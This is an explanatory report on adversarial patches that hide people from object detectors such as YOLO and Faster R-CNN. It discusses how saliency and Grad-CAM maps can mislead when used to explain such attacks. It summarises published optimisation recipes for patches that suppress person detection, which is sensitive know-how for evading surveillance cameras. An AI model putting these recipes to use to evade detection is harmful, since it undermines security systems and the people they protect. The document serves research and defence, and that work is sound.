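# Using saliency and class-activation maps to explain why adversarial patches work

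## Object detectors, adversarial patches and saliency maps

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker can choose freely and has optimised to make an image model err. The attacker can print the pattern and hold it up to a camera or paste it onto something in the scene. Some patches make a model report the wrong object. Others make an object detector, a model that draws labelled boxes around the things in an image, miss a person it would otherwise find. The optimisation produces the pattern but doesn't explain why it works. To explain it, researchers often compute a heat map of the image regions that influenced the detector's output, then infer a cause from features such as high values on the patch or lower values on the person. Whether that inference is sound depends on which of the detector's several scores the map explains and on what a heat map can measure.

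### How a detector scores boxes

One-stage detectors find and label all the objects in a picture in a single pass through one network. The best-known family is YOLO. The original version, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced in *You Only Look Once*, divides the image into an S × S grid of cells and makes the cell that contains an object's centre responsible for detecting that object. Each cell proposes B boxes. In the paper's main experiment S was 7 and B was 2, so the network proposed 98 boxes for every picture, however few objects it held. These proposals are the candidate boxes, and most of them are never shown to the user.

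Besides its position, a candidate box has two kinds of score. Objectness is the detector's score that the box contains any object at all. The class score is its score that the object, supposing there is one, belongs to a given class such as "person". The detector multiplies them:

score for class *i* = Pr(object) × Pr(class *i* | object)

(In the original formulation the objectness term also includes a factor for how well the box fits: the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area they cover together.)

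The detector then applies a threshold to the product of the objectness and class scores. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps a box with objectness 0.8 and a person score of 0.9, because the product is 0.72. If something cuts the objectness to 0.4, the product falls to 0.36 and the detector drops the box, even though the person score has not changed. Cutting the person score to 0.4 instead gives 0.32, and the detector also drops the box. The person is missing from the final output in both cases, so the output doesn't show which score fell.

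Several of the remaining boxes often cover the same object, so a last step removes duplicates. The usual method, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is to sort the boxes by score and then drop any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scored one. Engineers call this "non-maximum suppression", but "duplicate removal" is clearer here because the step is unrelated to a patch suppressing a detection.

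The patch experiments below used two later versions of YOLO. YOLOv2, presented in *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016), reduces a 416 × 416 pixel image to a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in total. For each box, it predicts objectness separately from the class scores. *YOLOv3* (2018) also keeps a separate objectness score for each box.

Two-stage detectors divide the work between two networks. In the standard example, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the first network proposes regions and gives each an objectness score, and the second classifies those regions and refines their edges.

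Not all current detectors have these parts. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a default output stage that returns at most 300 detections and needs no duplicate removal. An optional dense stage gives each of 8,400 candidates four box coordinates and one score per class, with no separate objectness score. Saying that a patch "lowers objectness" can therefore be a correct explanation for YOLOv2 but have no literal meaning for a 2026 detector like YOLO26.

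In YOLO, a box's score depends on more than the pixels inside the box. Redmon and colleagues stressed that their network uses features from the entire image to predict each box, and they credited this context for its low rate of false alarms on background. Later versions dropped the fully connected layers that linked every part of the image to every output, but stacked convolutions still mix information from a wide area. Pixels well outside a person's box, including those of a patch, can therefore change that person's score.

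### What a patch can do

The first adversarial patches targeted classifiers, models that give a whole image a single label. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a network classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker next to the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker to raise the average probability of "toaster" across many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so it worked in scenes that were not used to make it.

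The effect in that case is a wrong label. Brown and colleagues thought this happened because a classifier has to choose the most salient item in the image, and the patch was far more salient to the network than any real object. They therefore expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster, with no effect on its other detections. That may be true of a toaster patch, but it is not true of patches optimised to make detections disappear.

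Suppression attacks make a detector miss objects of a target class. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) did this to YOLOv2 with an on-object patch, which covers part of the object it hides. Their patch was a square of about 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on defences, credits them with the first physically realisable patches against person detectors.

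They froze the network's weights and changed only the pixels of the patch. At each step they pasted the patch onto people in photographs, with random changes of scale, rotation, brightness and noise, and ran the detector. They then adjusted the pixels to lower a chosen score, which was either the highest objectness in the image, the highest person score, or the product of the two. Two smaller penalties kept the colours printable and the pattern smooth. They compared the patches made with each of the three scores against a control patch of random noise.

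| Score the patch was built to lower | People still detected (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100 | 100 |
| None (random noise) | 87.14 | 94.02 |
| Class score | 77.58 | 82.08 |
| Objectness × class score | 39.31 | 42.8 |
| Objectness | 26.46 | 25.53 |

The detector scores perfectly without a patch because Thys and colleagues used its own output on the clean images as the correct answer. In the noise control, covering part of a person with a meaningless square hides about 13% of people, so that much of the effect doesn't require an adversarial pattern. The objectness patch hides nearly 74%. Position also mattered. Where the patch failed, it was mostly away from the centre of the person, and during optimisation it had only been placed at the centre.

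Lowering the class score gave a weak result because it tended to switch the person to another class and leave a detection in place. One patch, built to lower the product of the two scores, came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a switch counts as a missed person, so a table like this one mixes wrong labels with true suppression. Separating the two requires inspecting the candidate boxes.

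A distant patch hides an object without touching it. Lee and Kolter (2019) gave an early demonstration against YOLOv3 in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*. An earlier method, DPatch, also left the objects uncovered, but it was applied only to digital images, and its pixel values could fall outside the valid range for an image. Lee and Kolter clipped every value to that range, printed the patch on ordinary paper and put it in front of a webcam, where it made the detector miss objects elsewhere in the view.

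They did not pick a score to lower. They raised the detector's whole training loss, the quantity that training normally drives down and that adds up errors in box position, objectness and class. In their notation the patch δ is the solution of

max over δ of E[ J(h(A(δ, x, t)), y) ]

where A pastes the patch onto image x under a random transformation t, h is the detector, y is the set of correct boxes, J is the loss, and E is the average over images and transformations. The loss rises most when the detector finds none of the true boxes, and suppression follows from that. But the formula leaves open which score gives way. For the objectness patch of Thys and colleagues the answer is part of the recipe; for this one somebody has to measure it.

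Lee and Kolter measured their patch's effect using mean average precision, which summarizes how many objects a detector finds and how few false alarms it raises, averaged over classes. The patch reduced it from 55.4% to 13.8% when the detector kept every box scoring above 0.001, and from 40.9% to 7.2% at the threshold of 0.5 that is usual for live video. DPatch with clipped pixels reduced it only to 39.6% at the 0.001 threshold.

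These numbers are weaker evidence for suppression at a distance than they look. The patch landed at random places in the image, so it must sometimes have covered an object, and mean average precision falls with false alarms as well as with misses. The finished patch contained zebra stripes, and at the lowest threshold zebra was the class with the worst score, 1.27%. False detections of zebras on the patch would explain that score at least as well as missed real zebras. The webcam trials show the distant effect more plainly, but the patch had less influence on objects farther from it. When it stood at the side of the view, it had to be larger to work and still failed against the most confident detections.

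Neither kind of suppression is limited to one old network. *DisPatch* (2025), another paper on defences, tested three attacks that hide people from YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based detector DETR. All three detectors were vulnerable when undefended, though DETR was less so. Because those attacks put the pattern on the person, the results are weak evidence about patches far from the person.

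### From gradients to heat maps

Suppose someone brightens one pixel by a tiny amount and the person score drops slightly. The gradient at that pixel is the change in the score divided by the change in the pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every input value. Patch makers use these gradients to decide how to alter the pixels, and explainers draw the same gradients as a picture.

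That picture is the simplest saliency map, a heat map that shows how much each image region influences a chosen score. *CRAFT* (2022), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes the first such method as taking the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels.

"Influence" here means how much the score would respond to a small further change in a region, which is what the gradient measures. This can differ a good deal from how much the region has already contributed. An optimiser settles on a patch pattern once small changes have stopped helping, so a plain gradient map can be faint over a patch that caused the whole error.

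Other methods work on the network's internal layers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter, or channel, produces a feature map, which is a grid of activations that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. In YOLOv2 the last layers have 1,024 channels, each giving a 13 × 13 grid in which every number covers a square 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM, a common choice in patch research, weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds the maps together, and keeps the positive part of the sum. A map built at that layer is coarse, so a patch 100 pixels across spans about three cells in each direction. The blur around the patch in the finished picture comes from enlarging the grid.

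### Location, direction and mechanism

People who publish a heat map of a patched image tend to want answers to three different questions:

- Where in the image does the influence on the score come from?
- Does a given region raise the score or lower it?
- By what mechanism does the region's content change the score?

A saliency map directly shows the location of influence, in the narrow sense described above. It can help explain direction and mechanism only when combined with other evidence.

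A saliency map may not show whether a patch raises or lowers the person score. If the score is 4*a* − 3*b*, where *a* is an activation on the torso and *b* an activation on the patch, a map of gradient size colours both regions strongly, with values of 4 and 3, but does not show that the patch lowers the score. A map that keeps only positive influence leaves the patch blank, though the patch is what hid the person. A signed map shows the negative influence, but only for a tiny change to *b*, not for the presence or absence of the patch. A more straightforward test is an intervention, a deliberate change to the image or the model to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In this case, the patch is replaced with a harmless square of the same size in the same place, and the detector is run again. The square is needed because the noise control of Thys and colleagues showed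 that covering a person reduces detections by itself.

It is harder to tell from a saliency map how a patch works, because a hot spot on the patch fits several explanations. The patch may look like another object and determine the label. It may lower the objectness of boxes centred on the person, or it may attract high-scoring boxes to itself. Lee and Kolter found evidence for the last of these without using a saliency map. They plotted the confidence of the candidate boxes before duplicate removal and found most of the confident ones gathered at the patch. Their plot shows where the boxes went, but not how the patch suppressed the boxes on the real objects.

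Saliency maps generally show which regions influenced a prediction, but not which features of those regions mattered. In the bird-species example in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heat maps for different species nearly all highlight the head or upper body. The maps therefore look almost identical, and a reader can only guess whether colour, texture or shape determined the classification. Newer methods try to attach concepts to the highlighted regions, but in *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) still give the missing link between important pixels and meaningful concepts as their reason for developing another method.

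A map can also highlight the wrong location. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model used, rather than what looks convincing to people. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) cites a 2018 test in which some methods drew similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns of confirmation bias, since a map may seem to explain a decision and still be incorrect. This error is more likely with patches than with most subjects because the researcher knows where the patch is and already believes it to be the cause. A map that highlights the patch will therefore look right even if the method would have highlighted that spot regardless of what the model used.

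## Choosing which score to explain when a detection disappears

A saliency map explains a particular score computed by a model. If a patch makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster, the analyst can use the classifier's toaster score. But when a patch hides a person from a detector, the output contains no box for the person and therefore no score, so the analyst has to choose one from an earlier stage of the computation. Several are available, and their maps can differ for the same image.

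### Finding the candidate box

A detector scores many candidate boxes before it discards any. YOLOv4 scores (13² + 26² + 52²) × 3 = 10,647 candidates in a 416 × 416 image, as Limberg, Harter and colleagues (2022) point out in *YOLO*. Each candidate has four numbers for position and size, one objectness score and 80 class scores. Two-stage detectors also produce a pool of scored candidates before duplicate removal, and *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) treats that pool the same way as YOLO's.

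In a one-stage detector, each candidate has a fixed slot in the output grid, so the analyst can run the detector on the image without the patch, note which slot produced the person's box, and read the same slot with the patch in place. A low score there might only mean that the strong response has moved to a neighbouring slot. Limberg and colleagues found that usually one or two grid cells, and at most four, respond strongly to an object, and that shifting the image by a few pixels moves the strong response to the next cell. It is therefore safer to look at every candidate that overlaps the person well. In a two-stage detector, the proposed regions change with the image, so candidates can be matched only by overlap.

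### An invented example

Suppose the analyst has found the right candidate box and reads these scores from it. The numbers are invented.

| | Objectness | Person score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| With the patch | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.097 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps the box in the first row and drops it in the second. The product of objectness and the person score fell by a factor of 8.8. Objectness fell by a factor of 9 while the person score rose slightly, so objectness accounts for the whole loss.

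The person score never fell, so a map of it would not explain why the box disappeared. A reader who relies on the map anyway may conclude from a bright torso that the patch left the detection of the person intact, or from a bright patch that the patch wiped out the evidence for "person".

The two scores can differ like this because the person score is conditional on there being an object. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) explain in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* that YOLO's training pushes objectness towards zero on background but fits the class scores only where there are objects. This training does not tie low objectness to a low person score.

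Explaining the product looks like a way to avoid the choice. With *o* for objectness and *c* for the person score, its gradient is

gradient of (*o* × *c*) = *c* × (gradient of *o*) + *o* × (gradient of *c*)

With the patch in place, the weights are 0.97 on the objectness gradient and 0.10 on the person gradient, so the map mostly follows objectness. If the person score had collapsed instead, the weights would be reversed. The product therefore tends to emphasise whichever score fell, although the two gradients can also differ in size. This is useful when the analyst doesn't know which score fell, but it makes maps with and without the patch harder to compare. Without the patch, the weights are 0.95 and 0.90, which is an almost even mixture. Part of any difference between the two maps therefore comes from the change in weights, even if each score depends on the image in the same way as before.

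### What the different scores can reveal

A map of objectness can look quite different from a map of the class score for the same box. In *Explaining YOLO*, Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022) computed Grad-CAM separately from each score in a small version of YOLOv3. For a correctly detected pedestrian, the class map was strong mostly on people, including the detected one, while the objectness map was strong wherever there was a potential object. Their example is a street scene without a patch, so it shows only that the maps can differ.

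Objectness is the obvious score to explain for Thys and colleagues' strongest patch, because they optimised the patch to lower it. In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) also studied patches made by lowering objectness, but they drew Grad-CAM maps of the person class probability instead. The maps showed high values on the patches for the class they hide. To explain this, they compared two gradients at each pixel, one for objectness and one for the pixel's Grad-CAM score. The gradients pointed in opposite directions for 50.3% of patch pixels and only 7.93% of normal pixels.

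Liang and colleagues take the first figure as the cause of the hot patches, but the share would also be close to one half if the two directions were unrelated. The second figure may matter more for the choice of score. The directions rarely conflict on ordinary pixels, so a person map may be a tolerable substitute for an objectness map there, but not on the patch, which is the region the analyst most wants to understand.

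The class score is the right one to explain when the patch lowers it, as some patches do. Saha and colleagues placed a patch in the corner of the image, away from the objects it was meant to hide, and optimised it only against the class probability at the objects' locations, deliberately leaving out objectness. The patch cut YOLOv2's mean average precision from 76.04% to 55.42%. In a separate experiment they attacked objectness instead, and it fell to 58.49%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the class attack had 250 optimisation steps per image and the objectness attack had 2,000. But both attacks worked on the same detector, so explaining objectness is not a safe general rule for YOLO.

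Knowing which score the attacker tried to lower isn't enough to choose which one to explain. Objectness and class scores come from shared layers, so a patch optimised against one may also lower the other. The analyst should read both scores from the patched image before drawing any map, which takes one run of the detector. A detector without objectness, such as YOLO26, has only class scores to read.

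If a wrong label has replaced the right one, as when the detector of Thys and colleagues reported a teddy bear instead of a person, the analyst can explain the score of either class. A map for the teddy-bear score shows what supports the new label, while one for the person score shows what still supports the old label. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022) allow both in *DExT*, a toolkit that computes gradient maps for detectors. In their example, the one-stage detector EfficientDet-D0 labels a dog as a cat. They interpret the maps as evidence that the detector responded as if the dog had a long tail, but this is a guess about how the network used the highlighted pixels.

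*BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023) has better evidence for a similar case. Its method gives regions positive or negative values according to how they change a score. YOLOv5s, another one-stage detector, had labelled a dog as a horse. Kuroki and Yamasaki computed one map for "dog" and one for "horse", and the dog map contained more negative values. When they masked a few of the pixels with negative values for "dog", the detector returned the correct label.

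It is also possible to start from a box that the analyst supplies. The analyst draws a box where the person is, labels it "person", and explains how closely the detector's best candidate matches it. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced a score of this kind in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, which presents the method D-RISE. For detectors with an objectness score, it is

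match = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the class scores × objectness of the candidate

Kuroki and Yamasaki use a simpler version, the overlap multiplied by the score for the target class. They applied it to a person YOLOv5s had missed, with the correct box as the target. The negative values were concentrated on the background, and the detector found the person after they masked some of those pixels. No patch was involved, but explaining a suppressed detection also requires finding which regions lower the score.

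The score for a supplied target combines location, class and sometimes objectness, so a fall in the score could come from any of them. The best-matching candidate can also change from one altered copy of the image to the next, so the map may describe several boxes at once. For a patch, the map is therefore better suited to showing which regions matter than which part of the detector failed.

### Do gradient methods have a starting point?

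Petsiuk and colleagues claim that only their kind of method can use the supplied target. D-RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the candidate boxes change, so it can explain a box the detector never reported. They argue that gradient methods cannot do this for a missed object because "there's no starting point to propagate from." *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) presents a related view. It estimates the chance of error for each box in a detector's final output but counts missed objects separately, on the grounds that they have no internal representation associated with a predicted box.

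The second position is correct by definition, since that method works only on boxes that survive duplicate removal. The first is too strong, because the detector computes scores before it applies its threshold and removes duplicates, so the scores of rejected candidates exist and have gradients. Kirchknopf and colleagues traced each reported box back to its objectness and class outputs from this earlier stage and used those as the starting points for Grad-CAM.

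Padmanabhan and colleagues did the same for objects the detector missed, computing the gradient from the candidate box closest to the missed object. In one image, EfficientDet-D0 gave a motorcycle a score of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5, and the map highlighted the tank and the right throttle. In another, the one-stage detector SSD512 classified the closest box as background, with "person" as the second-highest-scoring class. The map covered the whole person and part of a boat.

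A weak score can produce a vivid map because Grad-CAM software usually stretches each map to fill the colour scale. Kirchknopf and colleagues found that a false "truck" looked like a confident error under this scaling, but much fainter when they scaled all the maps in the dataset together. Likewise, bright areas in a map of an objectness score of 0.10 don't mean that the detector came close to reporting the object.

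Part of the original objection survives. As Petsiuk and colleagues also point out, a detector has no candidate that corresponds exactly to an arbitrary box, so the closest one is a stand-in and another choice might give another map. Gradients also require access to the network. If a commercial service returns only its final boxes, there is nothing to start from. (D-RISE can come up empty in that case too, if none of the altered images produces a box near the object.)

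When a two-stage detector proposes no region over the object, the second network computes no person score for that place, and a gradient from the nearest region explains the score of something else. The analyst can still use the first network, which gives objectness scores to a dense grid of preset boxes before keeping the highest-ranked ones. Those scores may explain why the network dropped the person's region, but they don't distinguish a person from other classes of object.

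The likelihood of such a gap depends on the detector's design. For a 640 × 480 image, Faster R-CNN passes 1,000 proposals to its second stage, whereas the one-stage detector RetinaNet treats all 163,206 of its preset boxes as proposals. These counts come from *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022), a study of which component is at fault when a detector misses an object.

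### Locating the component that failed

Miller and colleagues distinguish five ways a detector can miss an object, which they call false negative mechanisms. The last column of the table below gives a score worth explaining for each mechanism. That column is this report's addition, since they did not write about saliency maps.

| Mechanism | What went wrong | Score to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | No proposed region fits the object | Objectness of the discarded first-stage boxes over the object |
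| Regressor | A proposal fitted the object, but the detector's adjustment of its edges spoiled the fit | The coordinates of the box |
| Interclass classification | A well-placed box scored high for a wrong class only | The wrong class score, alongside the right one |
| Background classification | No well-placed box scored high for any class | The right class score or objectness, whichever is low |
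| Classifier calibration | Duplicate removal dropped a correct box because a badly placed one scored higher | The score of the box that displaced it |

Box coordinates can be explained like any other output, and Padmanabhan and colleagues compute a separate gradient map for each of the four. In the last row, a map of the correct box could mislead, because that box's score may have been high enough. The competing box's high score is the one that needs explaining.

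To identify the mechanism, Miller and colleagues start with the adjusted boxes and ask whether any of them fits the object. A box fits if the area it shares with the object's true box is at least half the area the two cover together. The next steps depend on the answer:

- If a fitting box scores at least 0.3 for the right class, the detector had a correct detection and lost it in duplicate removal. This is classifier calibration.
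- If no fitting box reaches 0.3 for the right class but one does for a wrong class, it is interclass classification.
- If no fitting box reaches 0.3 for any class, it is background classification.
- If no adjusted box fits, they check the proposals as they stood before adjustment. A fitting proposal means that the regressor failed, and the absence of one means that the proposal process did.

YOLO needs one further step because the 0.3 threshold applies to the product of objectness and class score. In the invented example, the person's product is 0.097, so the procedure returns "background classification" if no other class scores high. That label identifies the right stage but not which factor fell, so the analyst still has to read objectness and the person score separately.

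They applied the procedure to Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and on ExDark, a collection taken in low light. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO (another table in the paper gives 30.0%), and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. On ExDark the rates were 28.4% and 30.3%. The misses divided as follows, in per cent:

| Mechanism | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
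|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | 20.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Regressor | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Interclass classification | 12.2 | 9.5 | 23.0 | 20.4 |
| Background classification | 58.2 | 77.9 | 54.0 | 66.9 |
| Classifier calibration | 7.1 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 12.7 |

Background classification was the most common mechanism in all four columns. In all of these cases in Faster R-CNN, the first network had picked out the object and the classifier then failed. A map of first-stage objectness would therefore explain a score that didn't cause the miss, the reverse of the invented example. The proposal process accounted for a fifth of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO, so missing regions were an obstacle to gradient maps there, but not the usual one.

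Most of this would not have been visible in the final output. Miller and colleagues compared their results with TIDE, a tool that sorts errors using only the reported boxes. Most of the misses that TIDE classed as localisation errors, a name that suggests a misplaced box, came from the classifier.

These results date from 2022 and cover older detectors and images without patches. Even among such images, the pattern changed with the conditions. When a person rotated objects in front of a humanoid robot, interclass classification became the main mechanism for both detectors. In images from robots exploring underground, background classification caused 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. A patch deliberately changes the conditions and often targets one particular score, so the analyst has to run the procedure on the patched images.

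## Computing a Grad-CAM map and the errors built into it

After choosing a candidate box and one of its scores, the analyst computes the map. Grad-CAM generalises an older method, CAM, which divides a score exactly among the cells of a feature grid. Grad-CAM works on many more networks, but it averages gradients and discards negative values, and either step can misrepresent a patch that hides an object.

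### CAM, where the map adds up to the score

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* for classifiers whose final layers have a specific structure. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, and the network averages each map to a single number. A single fully connected layer then computes a raw score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers, using learned weights. A softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one.

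Averaging over cells and summing over channels are both additions, so their order doesn't matter. Summing over channels first gives a value for each cell of the grid:

map value at a cell = sum over channels of (channel's weight for the class × channel's activation at that cell)

These values add up to the raw class score, apart from a constant factor and a bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. A cell with a value of −2 lowered the score, and a cell with a value of 4 raised it by twice as much.

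Networks such as AlexNet and VGGnet did not have this averaging step at the end. Zhou and colleagues replaced their fully connected layers with it and retrained them, which lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases. This workaround is of little use in patch research because the retrained network is no longer the one the patch fooled.

### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided retraining by using gradients in place of the learned weights. The score can be any differentiable output, including the objectness of a candidate box. The steps are:

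1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer. A*ₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the activation of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*.
2. Compute the gradient of the score *y* with respect to every one of these activations.
3. For each channel, average the gradients over all *Z* cells of the grid. This average is the channel's weight, α*ₖ*.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
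5. Replace every negative total with zero. (Engineers call this operation a ReLU.)
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by interpolation, and colour it.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are:

α*ₖ* = (1/*Z*) × Σ*ᵢⱼ* ∂*y*/∂A*ₖ*(*i*, *j*)

map(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ*ₖ* α*ₖ* A*ₖ*(*i*, *j*))

In a network with the CAM ending, the gradients within a channel are all equal, so averaging them loses nothing. Up to step 4, Grad-CAM then gives the CAM map times a constant. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for a purpose-built classifier that reserves R feature maps for each class. The weights are 1/R for the class's own maps and zero for all others, so the Grad-CAM map is a plain average of the class's own maps. In other networks, averaging the gradients can hide differences between cells.

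Selvaraju and colleagues checked how well Grad-CAM maps reflected the model's behavior by comparing them with occlusion maps, which record how the score changes when a mask covers each part of the image. The average rank correlation over 2,510 images was 0.254, higher than CAM's 0.208 but still weak.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that their 14 × 14 maps could miss thin objects such as bicycles. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GoogLeNet with 7 × 7 and 14 × 14 grids. The 7 × 7 version classified images better but located objects worse, with a localization error of 60.09% against 56.40% for the 14 × 14 version.

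### Which layer to use

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because it has high-level features and still keeps some information about position. Their evidence was mostly visual. Maps from shallower layers located the object progressively worse. In a 200-layer network, the maps changed little from one layer to the next, except where the grid size changed.

Later measurements mostly support their advice. *CASE* (2025) found that the final convolutional layer of the classifier DenseNet-201 had fewer than 20 active channels per class, yet its maps distinguished the classes better. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) deleted the pixels that various methods ranked highest and measured the classifier's confidence. Deleting Grad-CAM's top pixels had the least effect when the maps were made at the input layer, but at the final layer the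 first deletion changed the prediction for most methods.

These tests used classifiers, and a patch complicates the choice of layer. Each cell in the last layer draws on a wide area of the image, so a patch may have altered the activations in the cells over the person. The map then highlights the person even though the patch caused the change. An earlier layer separates the patch from the person better, but its grid usually has more cells, all represented by one average gradient.

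### Raw scores and probabilities

Selvaraju and colleagues start from the raw class score, before the softmax. Starting from the probability can give a different map, because a probability depends on the scores of all the classes. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derived the relation between the two. Let M*c* be the raw-score map for class *c* before step 5, and let p*c* be that class's probability. The map of the probability is then

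p*c* × sum over the other classes *k* of p*k* × (M*c* − M*k*)

up to a constant. The formula subtracts the map of each rival class in proportion to that rival's probability. In one of Cai's examples, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the raw-score map for "tiger cat" also covers the dog, while the probability map does not.

The probability map fades when p*c* is almost 1, because every other p*k* is then almost 0. In Cai's tests, a classifier gave an axolotl a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the map failed to highlight the animal. The map also fades when a patch pushes p*c* towards zero, because p*c* multiplies the whole expression. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests that Grad-CAM may do better with raw scores for this reason. To stop the map fading, Cai adds the logarithm of the probability to the raw score and explains the sum.

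Raw scores are also partly arbitrary, because the softmax ignores any amount added equally to the raw scores of all classes. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, point out that adding a constant to every cell of every class map therefore changes the CAM map but not the model's predictions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering a network so that it adds the same extra term to every raw score. This badly distorted the raw-score Grad-CAM maps but left the output probabilities unchanged. Although the attack requires access to the network, which a printed patch doesn't provide, it shows that a raw-score map can contain patterns that have no bearing on the decision.

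For objectness, it hardly matters whether the map is computed from the single raw score or from the output of the sigmoid, the function YOLOv3 uses to convert that score to a number between 0 and 1. Using the sigmoid's output multiplies every gradient by the same positive factor, which disappears when the software rescales the colours. The two maps differ only if the output is so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient rounds to zero.

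### Evidence against the object

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they want to see what supports a class, and they expect negative regions to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested how well the maps locate objects by drawing a box around the largest hot region and comparing it with the object's true box, so a map scores well when it outlines the object. Without step 5, the error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. When they instead replaced each gradient with its absolute value, the error was 58.19%, slightly below the original 59.65%, even though taking the absolute value discards the gradient's sign. The test therefore can't show whether an explanation should keep negative evidence.

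Step 5 also leaves a suppressing patch blank when the total in its cells is negative. Kim and colleagues consider this a violation of a basic requirement that a location should receive a non-zero value if changing it alters the output.

A positive Grad-CAM map may reveal little about why a class's probability fell, as an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows. They added faint adversarial noise to a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, and the classifier VGG-16 then assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located both animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues took as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to such noise. But the intact "boxer" map explains almost nothing about the drop in that class's probability. A class can lose nearly all its probability because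 another class's raw score has risen, and the map for the raw "boxer" score does not reflect the "airliner" score.

The same paper offers a partial remedy, which it calls a counterfactual explanation. It reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging:

α*ₖ* = (1/*Z*) × Σ*ᵢⱼ* −∂*y*/∂A*ₖ*(*i*, *j*)

The remaining steps are the same. The new map shows the regions where the original total was negative, and removing what is there should make the model more confident in the class. Step 5 discarded this half of the signed map, so an analyst studying suppression should compute both halves and colour them on one scale. Despite its name, the method doesn't remove anything from the image or run the network again. It also still uses the averaging in step 3.

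*Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a second output branch to the classifier. The softmax still makes the prediction, while the new branch, which uses sigmoids, produces maps with signed values. These maps describe the added branch, so they are weaker evidence about a patch that fooled the softmax output.

### A patch on a 2 by 2 grid

The averaging error is easiest to see with one channel and four cells. The numbers below are invented, and the patch occupies the first cell.

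| | Patch | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the person score | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM with negated gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient, cell by cell | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The mean gradient is (−1 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by this mean, so its map equals the activations and the patch is the hottest cell. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives 3 × −1 = −3 for the patch. If the person score is linear in the activations, setting the patch's activation to zero would raise the score by 3.

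The counterfactual map doesn't reveal the error. The negated gradients average −1, the totals are −3, −1, 0 and 0, and step 5 sets all four totals to zero. An analyst who computed both maps would find the patch hot in the ordinary Grad-CAM map and blank in the counterfactual one, and would probably conclude that the patch supports "person". The hot patches that Liang and colleagues found in their person maps could have arisen this way, even if the patches lowered the person score.

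The cell-by-cell product can still mislead if it is displayed badly. If the software sets negative values to zero, the row becomes 0, 3, 0, 0 and the patch disappears from the map. Kim and colleagues describe another common scaling, which subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. That gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, so two cells with no effect look moderately important and the patch looks the least important. A two-colour scale centred on zero avoids both problems.

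Averaging the gradients within a channel does no harm when they are equal, but in a detector they can be very unequal. YOLOv2's final layer computes each box's scores from one cell of its 13 × 13 grid, so for any one box, 168 of the 169 gradients in each channel of the preceding layer are zero. Grad-CAM still applies the average to all 169 cells.

### HiResCAM and its guarantee

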